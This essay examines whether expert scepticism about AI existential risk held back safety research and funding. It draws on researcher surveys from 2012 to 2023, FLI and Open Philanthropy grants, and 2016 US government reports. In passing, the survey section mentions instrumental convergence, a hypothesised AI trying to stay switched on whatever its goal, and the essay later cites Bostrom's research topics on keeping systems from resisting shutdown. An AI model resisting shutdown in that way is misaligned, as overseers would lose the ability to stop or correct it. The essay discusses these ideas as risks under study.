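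Ticking "more than 25 years" did not show whether someone was worried about superintelligence. The answer covered very different forecasts. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked it, and so would the one who commented "Centuries most likely. But not never." Stuart Russell ticked it too, and in the reply that he and Allan Dafoe published in November, he complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer. By Etzioni's rule even Bostrom was unworried, because he also leaned towards late dates. In a World Economic Forum article of December 2014, two advocates of safety research said they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted safety work to begin anyway because they thought that work would take several decades.

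Three-quarters of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, which is awkward for anyone who thought the idea was confused or impossible. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, but that overstates the answers, because nobody had ticked "inevitable".

Etzioni answered on 2 November. He was pleased that both sides wanted to judge claims about AI risk by data, and said his article had offered some. He also thought the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat", and wrote that time would tell on the remaining differences. In an interview for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), he had already conceded that malevolent AI was "a reasonable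 thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, though neither urgent nor imminent. His article's headline, which he may not have written, went well beyond that position.

### The survey he was trying to correct

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey of 549 people whom they approached in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 (31%) responded. The survey included a question about danger, in which respondents had to assume that machines would some day do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave existential catastrophe 18%.

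Etzioni had good reason to distrust that average. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The 72 from two meetings on artificial general intelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, and the 43 from a meeting on the philosophy of AI put it at 18%. The other two groups were mostly technical researchers with no particular tie to Oxford. In a Greek professional association, 26 of about 250 members replied and put the chance at 6%. Among the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, 29 replied and put it at 8%. The average across these two groups, weighted by number of replies, is about 7%.

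Even that may be too high. Seventy-one of the top hundred researchers did not answer, and anyone who thought the subject silly had a reason to ignore the invitation, since it had Bostrom's name on it and mentioned his coming book on superintelligence.

Dafoe and Russell relied on the most-cited group, and wrote that more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or worse. The group had 29 respondents, so more than half could be as few as 15, and "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment as well as extinction. Still, people who regarded the danger as science fiction would not have given existential catastrophe an 8% chance. The group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2050, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

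The two surveys conflict less than the dispute suggests. If 75% of experts expect superintelligence eventually, and experts give catastrophe an 8% chance once machines reach human level, a crude multiplication gives 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06, or a 6% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date. The surveys' groups and definitions differ, so the 6% figure means little. But the calculation does show that someone could accept all of Etzioni's data and still think the risk worth some attention.

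### An important problem that could wait

The best evidence from the years of the op-eds is a survey from May and June 2016, reported in Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The organisers invited all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They offered payment and kept the topic out of the invitation, and 352 people (21%) replied. Slate Star Codex welcomed the result as a fairly good cross-section of mainstream opinion, because this time nobody had "oversampled" futurist conferences. The organisers were hardly neutral, since Dafoe was one of them and FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the work.

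The definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter this time, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of this within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a nearly identical question, about machines being able to take over every occupation, the figure was 122 years. Researchers agreed that such machines were a long way off, but rewording the question could shift the forecast by 77 years.

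The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought this was especially notable coming from scientists talking about their own project, but added in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". People who want to register a slight possibility often write 5% without meaning one in twenty.

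The most useful questions for judging the op-eds were about Russell's argument. Respondents read his passage about neglected variables, where he warns that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then rated the problem.

| Does this point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
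| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Although 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Grace's summary on the AI Impacts page describes "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The premises did have broad support, but the published figures show much less for the conclusion. If the conclusion is that people should work on the problem now, 36% supported it counting "as valuable" answers as support, and 8% without them.

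Grace and colleagues found that 48% of respondents nonetheless wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while 12% wanted it to have a lower one. The two answers are compatible. If one researcher in a thousand worked on Russell's problem, a respondent could want five times as many and still consider the work less valuable than computer vision. The survey also defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and formally verifying AI systems, as well as studying existential risk, so some of the 48% may have had no interest in superintelligence.

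Senior researchers were less likely to respond. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents. This matters because senior researchers write the op-eds and sit on the committees. However, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence.

### What changed after 2016

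By 2019 the share of researchers who wanted more safety research seemed to have jumped. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) put it at 68%. The survey went to 3,030 researchers, most of them authors at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and the rest drawn from the 2016 survey. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

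But Zhang and colleagues had also changed the definition of safety research. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. In 2019 it meant making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. Fifteen percent of respondents called themselves "very familiar" with the subject, which the questionnaire equated with having worked on it. Far fewer than 15% of machine learning researchers were working on existential risk in 2019, which means many of the respondents must have been thinking of ordinary reliability. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new definition may explain the rise.

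Their companion paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), points, if anything, towards less worry. The 373 people who answered the question gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The definition of human-level machines had also changed for most of them, and the overall balance of good and bad expectations was not significantly different from 2016.

The 2019 team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them individually, so a change of sample cannot explain a change of opinion in this group. Their combined date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. The group was too small to show whether three years of sceptical commentary had made its members think dangerous AI was more remote.

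The next surveys settle the question of wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the 2016 definition of safety research again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Open Philanthropy and another funder of safety work paid for the project.

| Survey | People approached | Replies | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more safety research |
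|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two sets of conference-goers, a Greek association, 100 most-cited authors | 170 (31%) | Mean 18% (most-cited: 8%) | Not asked |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 (41%) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | Median 5% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors, plus 2016 respondents | 524 (17%) | Median 2% | 68%, new definition |
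| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | Median 5%, mean 14% | 68% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 (15%) | Median 5%, mean 9% | 70% |

With the old wording restored, support for more safety research was about 19 points higher in 2022 than in 2016. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so 167 people answered this one in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Using the later paper's figure of 49% for 2016, the standard error of the difference is √(0.49 × 0.51/167 + 0.68 × 0.32/263), or about 5 points. The 19-point gap is about four times that, too large to attribute to chance.

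It is harder to say whether anyone changed their mind. The 2016 survey invitation went to 1,634 people, and the 2022 response rate implies that more than 4,000 were invited that year. Many of the 2022 respondents would have been newcomers, perhaps students in 2016, who brought different opinions with them. The four venues added in 2023 matter less, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample gave very similar answers to everyone else's.

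Support for safety research had already risen by the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before several leading experts publicly changed their minds in 2023. The rise did not depend on researchers thinking that powerful AI was closer. Between 2016 and 2022, their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year it fell to 2047, but support for safety research rose by only two points. Etzioni and Ng had argued that there was little reason to worry because powerful AI was far off, but researchers' timelines and their support for safety research changed almost independently.

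The share of respondents who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field also rose, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. Although support for safety work had grown, the mean chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell between 2022 and 2023, and the share who put that chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

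Respondents in other samples were less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of 6,323 people took part, so that figure deserves even less weight than the others.

### Did sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who dismiss the risk more often do so after studying the case for it or without having encountered it. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of participants were academics, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

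Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for Russell's point that a machine will try to stay switched on whatever its goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

The people who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The connection is real but weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried. Scepticism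 could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject silly seldom read up on it.

Field partly tested whether sceptics were simply unfamiliar with the argument. Participants read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell and a news article that avoided existential risk, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. A few minutes' reading may be too little to change minds, and only 87 people reached this stage. But if unfamiliarity explained the scepticism, one would expect Russell's excerpt to change opinions a little more.

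### Indifference and hostility

The op-ed writers' views on timing and priorities were fairly typical of their profession. Ng's view that there was nothing useful to do yet was a blunter version of what 63% of the 2016 respondents thought about Russell's problem. Crawford's priorities also had support. In 2019, researchers ranked bias in criminal justice among the most important issues for companies and governments to manage over the next ten years, and they gave less weight to aligning AI with human values than the American public did. Far fewer researchers, about one in nine in 2016, agreed with the critics who denied that there was any real problem.

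Outright opposition to safety research was about as rare. Besides the 12% who wanted less of it in 2016, 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Far more people gave it low priority. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least some must have agreed with both. Most had probably not given the matter much thought, as only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

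Researchers were more dismissive of the public discussion of AI than of safety research. In 2022, 59% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the field, as did 55% in 2023. A professor who held that view could dismiss a newspaper story about killer robots and still vote to fund work on making AI reliable. A student who heard only the comment about the story would have thought the professor dismissed safety research too.

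The split is also much older than the op-eds. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

None of these surveys can show how researchers treated colleagues who worked on safety. Personal recollections and private conversations, such as the 25 that Open Philanthropy held with researchers, are better evidence. A small hostile minority could still have affected hiring. If 11% of professors thought the problem unreal, a hiring committee of five professors drawn at random would have about a 44% chance (1 − 0.89⁵) of including at least one of them.

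## Did dismissal hold back private donors?

Academics who dismissed AI safety could vote against job candidates, but they had no control over private donations. Their dismissal could hold back donors only by persuading them or by deterring the researchers they wanted to fund. It did not persuade the donors who built up AI safety between 2014 and 2019. Their giving rose steeply, and the largest of them sought out sceptics before committing. It is much harder to establish how many other donors stayed away because of what experts said.

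### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The best figures for the early years come from Seb Farquhar, whose estimates AI Impacts republished in February 2017.

| Year | Estimated spending | Growth | Where the increase came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 87% | MIRI and the first safety researchers at companies |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 100% | FLI's grants and more company researchers |
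| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | 60% | New university centres and larger existing groups |

If the forecast was right, spending would have grown sixfold in three years, though Farquhar called the forecast "a very loose guess". The dollar increase in 2017 was the largest of the three, so that year's lower growth rate is not a sign that donors were losing interest.

The series counts only explicit work on existential risk from superintelligence, so it leaves out near-term AI policy and ordinary computer science. It also combines donors' money with companies' own spending. To estimate company spending, Farquhar guessed how many researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000, which includes overheads and computing. His estimates were zero for 2014, about $0.7 million for 2015 and about $1.6 million for 2016. Without company spending, the total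 still grew by 47% in 2015 and 92% in 2016.

Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, often well after a donor promised it. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. So the doubling in 2016 mostly reflects decisions donors made in the first half of 2015, when newspapers had only just begun to quote sceptics. If the op-eds of 2016 and 2017 deterred donors, the shortfall would appear in 2018 or 2019, after the series ends.

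The field was also so small that one donor could transform it. FLI's grants, funded mostly by Elon Musk, made up roughly two-thirds of the 2016 increase.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk was moved to fund the programme by the long list of AI researchers who signed FLI's open letter, Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said at the time, adding that he agreed with them.

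Musk had been calling AI an existential threat for months by then, so the letter probably affected when he gave and to whom more than whether he was worried. Still, if support from well-known researchers can help bring in $10 million, their scorn could presumably deter a less committed donor. Musk's case makes the slowdown hypothesis more plausible, even though he gave generously.

FLI planned to award about $6 million of the money in a first round. Nearly 300 applicants responded to its call for research projects and new centres on policy and forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy, these were the first grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising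 proposals unfunded. In about May 2015, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After the review panel met in late June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

FLI announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in awards on 1 July, and kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later. Three teams were developing ways for AI systems to learn what people prefer by watching their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had a project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other winners were to study how AI could explain its decisions, how to keep its economic effects beneficial and how to keep weapons under human control. A good deal of the money therefore went to work that had little to do with superintelligence.

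About one applicant in eight succeeded, which suggests that in 2015 the field lacked money more than it lacked academics willing to take it. The number of applicants slightly overstates the supply, since Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect.

The winners included AAAI president Tom Dietterich, former AAAI president Manuela Veloso, and Francesca Rossi, president of the body that runs IJCAI. Whatever stigma the subject carried did not deter people at the top of the profession, but they had the least to lose, and it might have deterred a junior lecturer.

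### Small grants and relabelled work

Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* says staff were somewhat surprised by this, because they would expect a single graduate student to cost more.

The rules of the competition explain part of this. After hearing from the expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that it was more likely to fund proposals for less than $100,000. It also capped overheads, the share that a university takes for running costs, at 15%. Musk's money came on the condition that FLI spend $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would have left money unspent in the later years, so Lempel helped restructure about ten budgets to fit this schedule.

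Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy never learned why these applicants left, so their withdrawals can't simply be attributed to ridicule. Several others who were thinking of leaving complained that the application was hardly worth the trouble, and the foundation blamed long proposals, modest grants and the pressure to ask for less. A busy professor with other funding might have turned down $60,000 a year for these reasons alone.

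Daniel Dewey, by then the foundation's programme officer for AI, had helped FLI run the competition, so he was partly judging his own work in the 2017 review. FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. That is a little over one paper per project after a year and a half, which is reasonable for so little money. The workshop figure is harder to interpret because taking part can mean giving one talk.

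Dewey thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme, and good enough that Open Philanthropy would have considered funding them itself. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. He had little confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

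Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. To the extent that researchers relabeled their work this way, donors bought less new safety research than the $7 million suggests. Such relabeling would also count against a strong version of the stigma story. People don't put an embarrassing label on their existing work for a small grant, so FLI's label, "robust and beneficial" AI, must have been respectable enough by 2015. That doesn't show that a proposal about human extinction would have been as respectable.

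The review tentatively credits the programme with making safety research seem more legitimate. The staff also had the impression that popular articles had become more accurate about the risks and more sympathetic to the people who raised them, but they did not know how much the grants had helped.

### Looking for sceptics

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. His long post is the best direct evidence of how a large donor dealt with expert doubt. The foundation chose its causes by how important, neglected, and tractable a problem was, with "tractable" meaning that somebody could do useful work on it. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but concerns about tractability had held him back.

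Karnofsky had given a lot of weight to the argument that today's technical work would probably be irrelevant because the designers of very powerful AI would use very different methods. This is Andrew Ng's objection in a more careful form. By 2016 Karnofsky gave it less weight because he now saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world, on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was substantial worthwhile work to do, however long such AI took to arrive. So a sceptical argument did delay this donor, but Karnofsky does not say that he got it from any expert, and a cautious philanthropist could easily have thought of it alone.

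The foundation's staff then spent a couple of months testing its plans on AI researchers they did not already know well, putting "particular effort into seeking out skeptics and potential critics". They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post. About three-quarters of those were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

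Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. It spoke to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, but a few prominent people it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the people it spoke to had not spent much time on the question but seemed generally supportive, and the staff became slightly more positive about the cause after these conversations.

If "a couple" means two, then 8% of the 25 people it had spoken to were strong sceptics. Including the ten it had not yet spoken to, the share could range from 6%, if none of them were strong sceptics, to 34% (12 of 35), if all of them were. In the 2016 survey, 11% of researchers said Russell's problem was not real, which is towards the bottom of that range.

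The setting may also have made the researchers agreeable. The conversations were confidential, so nobody had to defend a public position, but the researchers were talking to a foundation that planned to spend money in their field. Time was often short too, and it is easy to support someone else's plan in a brief conversation. I would not read the 25 conversations as a measure of the profession's opinion, but they show what the donor heard, which is what matters for explaining what it did next.

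### Fear of hostility and the appeal of neglect

Expert opinion still affected how Open Philanthropy worked. Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would produce crude newspaper stories and then premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed such regulation might "become hostile to the idea of discussing potential risks". He also thought that pushing a line of research without support from leading AI researchers could make people take the whole subject less seriously. The foundation spent part of those months on a communications strategy. It resolved to keep mentioning the benefits of AI and to seek a lot of advice before any major grant.

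Open Philanthropy also insisted on expert review. FLI had used a panel of experts to choose among proposals, and Open Philanthropy said it would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing. Any sensible funder of technical research would want expert review, whether or not the field was ridiculed. But consulting busy researchers is slow, and Karnofsky warned that the foundation might not recommend large amounts of money for a long time. If fear of hostility reduced the foundation's giving, it probably did so by causing delays.

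Neglect of AI safety, by contrast, counted in favour of giving, so the absence of other donors could lead the foundation to give more. Karnofsky wrote that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks, and that he knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale.

In a simple model, one donor could fully offset a drop in what others give. Suppose the good done by total spending *S* is *k* log *S*, where *k* measures how productive the research is. The next dollar is then worth *k*/*S*, which falls as spending rises. A donor who keeps giving until the next dollar is worth only some minimum, *r*, will bring the total up to *S* = *k*/*r*, whatever the other donors do. If this target is $20 million and others give $8 million, the donor adds $12 million. If ridicule halves the others' giving to $4 million, the donor adds $16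 million, and the total is still $20 million.

Ridicule that deters researchers has a different effect, because it lowers *k*. If losing those researchers cuts the field's productivity by a quarter, the target falls to $15 million and the donor gives less. On these assumptions, a columnist who deters doctoral students reduces both the field's research and its funding, whereas deterring other donors does no financial harm.

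Real donors don't fill funding gaps so easily. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff time than by money, and Karnofsky saw few grants ready to make, so it could not have replaced a missing donor within the year. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", where close advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced his views. That is a fair worry about his judgment, but such an echo chamber also helps to explain why dismissive op-eds had so little effect on him.

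### Open Philanthropy's grants to 2019

The foundation's giving grew enormously after that decision, through the years when the dismissive commentary was most prominent. The GitHub user riceissa (2017) compiled a list of the foundation's published AI grants up to August 2017. The table adds the larger later awards for which amounts are available, so its rows for 2018 and 2019 are partial totals.

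| Year of award | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | FLI $1.19m, to pass on to the winners of its competition |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley $5.56m; George Mason $0.26m | MIRI $0.50m; Electronic Frontier Foundation $0.20m; AI Impacts $0.03m |
| 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.40m; FHI $2.00m; UCLA School of Law $1.54m | OpenAI $30m; MIRI $3.75m; Distill $0.03m |
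| 2018 | FHI $12.25m, partly for other subjects; fellowships for doctoral students $1.14m | Ought $0.53m |
| 2019 | Georgetown $55m; fellowships for doctoral students $2.33m | MIRI $2.65m |

The table includes no companies because OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received its grant in 2017. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, but counting the grant as company funding for that reason would suggest a shift towards industry that the donor did not choose.

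That one grant to OpenAI makes up 69% of the $43.7 million in AI grants listed up to August 2017. Universities received 86% of the remaining $13.7 million. The displacement hypothesis predicts that specialist donors will mostly fund work outside ordinary university departments. The grants fit this prediction poorly unless OpenAI is included, although the university share counts FHI, which was hardly an ordinary department.

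It is also unclear how much of the $30 million was for safety. According to *OpenAI — General Support*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research in general. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years, but Farquhar's forecast for 2017 counts less than half a million dollars for safety researchers at OpenAI. The donor was partly seeking influence. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

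The yearly totals also depend on how grants are dated. The 2017 grants in the table come to about $39.7 million if we count the whole OpenAI grant in the year it was awarded, but $19.7 million if we count only its first year's payment. The same problem arises in 2019, when a single award of $55 million over five years founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists CSET among the foundation's grants for better advice to governments, on subjects such as technological competition between great powers, and many people would not call that AI safety research.

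A count of AI grants alone can miss the FHI award, because the money also covered biosecurity and macrostrategy. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of the award and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. The effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, according to a rough count from the foundation's records. Combining that figure with Farquhar's series to calculate a growth rate would be a mistake, because he was estimating the cost of work in progress and included companies.

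Some smaller grants are better evidence of academic attitudes. Two years after Yoshua Bengio appeared among the doubters in Popular Science, his institute accepted $2.4 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). The doctoral fellowships listed in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* doubled in value between 2018 and 2019. MIRI, whose work was furthest from mainstream AI, received $500,000 in 2016 and the two much larger awards that Open Philanthropy records for 2017 and 2019.

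Comparing AI with biosecurity gives a crude check on whether dismissal made Open Philanthropy timid. It funded both as catastrophic risks, but biosecurity had long-established support from governments and universities. Up to August 2017, riceissa's list has $26.7 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $43.7 million for AI. Without the largest grant in each field, the totals are $10.7 million for biosecurity and $13.7 million for AI. The two fields needed different things, so the comparison can't show what AI would have received if experts had been less dismissive. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy held back because famous scientists found the subject silly.

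### The donors who did not arrive

Most other large donors did not follow the foundation. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the foundation's work, Dewey (2017) said that few other funders had entered the field over the previous year. He had thought it quite possible that many would, because advanced AI was getting so much attention. This is the most suggestive evidence that something was keeping private money away.

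Dismissal is one of several possible reasons private donors held back. Some might have found the subject too speculative on their own, as Karnofsky did for years. Others may have assumed that Musk and Open Philanthropy were already funding it adequately. By 2016 Musk had turned his time and much of his money to OpenAI, and other rich people who worried about AI could follow him into building it. Safety research was also hard to fund. Dewey's team made grants to academics only after long conversations about their research, because the team's own interests were unusual and difficult to explain, and few donors had staff who could hold such conversations.

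Some general foundations also contributed. Britain's Leverhulme Trust, which funds research in many disciplines, helped pay for the Berkeley centre, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016. Early in 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre, about four times Farquhar's figure for all AI safety spending in 2016. AI Impacts noted that the centre's exact plans were still unspecified, so it was unclear whether any of the money would go to the risks that worried Musk.

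Dewey found that talking to researchers was easier than expected. The more of them his team met, the easier it became to find projects that both sides thought worthwhile. This fits the surveys, in which most researchers gave the problem low priority but few were hostile to it. A donor whose staff talked to researchers would have learned this, but one who knew them only from newspapers might have concluded that the whole profession thought the subject was nonsense.

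None of the donors described here says that expert opinion put them off, but all of them did give. Nobody knows how many others asked a professor about AI risk and then gave their money to something else. Even one more donor could have mattered a great deal in the early years, when $2 million would have more than doubled the field's 2014 spending.

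## Did dismissal keep government science agencies away?

The US government had far more money for AI research than any private donor. It spent over $1 billion in 2015, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, while the AI safety field spent about $3.28 million, according to an estimate that AI Impacts republished. Adding one percent of the federal money would have roughly quadrupled the field's spending. Federal agencies paid for a good deal of work on making AI reliable, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of academic computer science, did not open a dedicated safety programme until 2023, and a private donor paid for part of it. Dismissal by experts could plausibly explain the delay, because academics have more say over government grants than over private gifts.

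### Who decides on a public grant

At NSF, a programme officer publishes a call for proposals that sets out which topics are welcome. The officer then recruits other researchers in the field to review the applications, usually as a panel, and recommends which ones to fund. Many officers are academics on leave from a university. Open Philanthropy could fund work despite a professor's scorn, but an NSF officer who often recommended projects that reviewers had dismissed would soon have trouble justifying those choices given the panel's scores.

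Peer review could hurt an unpopular subject even if only a few researchers dismissed it. Of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016, 11% thought Russell's problem was not real. If an officer drew three reviewers at random from that group, the chance of getting at least one who thought so would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. When there is money for only a fraction of proposals, one very low score can be enough for rejection.

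Indifference would do more damage than hostility. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers would come from the 63% who thought the problem less valuable to work on than others in AI is 3 × 0.63² × 0.37 + 0.63³, or about 69%. Real applicants would face better odds, since reviewers also judge the quality of a proposal and officers can look for sympathetic experts. Still, a reviewer who has to rank proposals can turn down safety work without feeling any contempt for it.

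The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, relies much less on panels of peers. Gallo, writing for the Congressional Research Service, describes a flat organisation whose programme managers serve limited terms and are free to take risks on new ideas. It also had a large budget, with a request of $3.17 billion for 2018. If scornful reviewers were the main obstacle to public money, some DARPA manager would probably have funded what NSF's panels would not.

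### What experts told the White House

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops on AI and asked for written advice. It received responses from 161 people and organisations. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from these on safety and long-term risk. MIRI wanted more safety research and chose the extracts, but it included plenty of sceptics.

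Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail AI research. In the same submission he asked for public money to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". He thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine, and that engineers in other fields already knew a lot about preventing it. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". He thought exaggerated optimism and pessimism were both harmful, and feared that disappointed hopes could lead to a backlash against AI research.

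Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", but then quoted the Future of Life Institute approvingly on the need to support AI safety research. None of the sceptics in these extracts asked the government not to fund AI safety.

Officials also received direct requests for alignment funding. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work early on systems that learn what people want, instead of reacting to serious problems later. Bostrom offered four "shovel ready" topics, including interruptibility (keeping a learning system from resisting when people try to stop it) and scalable oversight (making a system behave as if people were watching it closely even when they can check its work only occasionally).

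### The official reports of 2016

The sceptics had their most direct opportunity to advise funders in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016 by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Brooks, Etzioni and Calo sat on the 17-member panel that wrote the report. The panel hoped to help AI researchers and their funders set priorities, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe and reliable.

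The panel wanted more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society, which is close to what Crawford and Calo were asking for. Its list leaves out loss of control over advanced systems, partly because the panel looked only as far as 2030 and only at life in North American cities. Grosz and Stone (2018), who had led the project, explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they call general-purpose AI "science fiction".

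They also say the study helped shape the White House workshops and the reports that followed. Its published text can't have shaped the workshops, because the one on safety took place in June and the study came out on 1 September. Panel members may have talked to officials before then.

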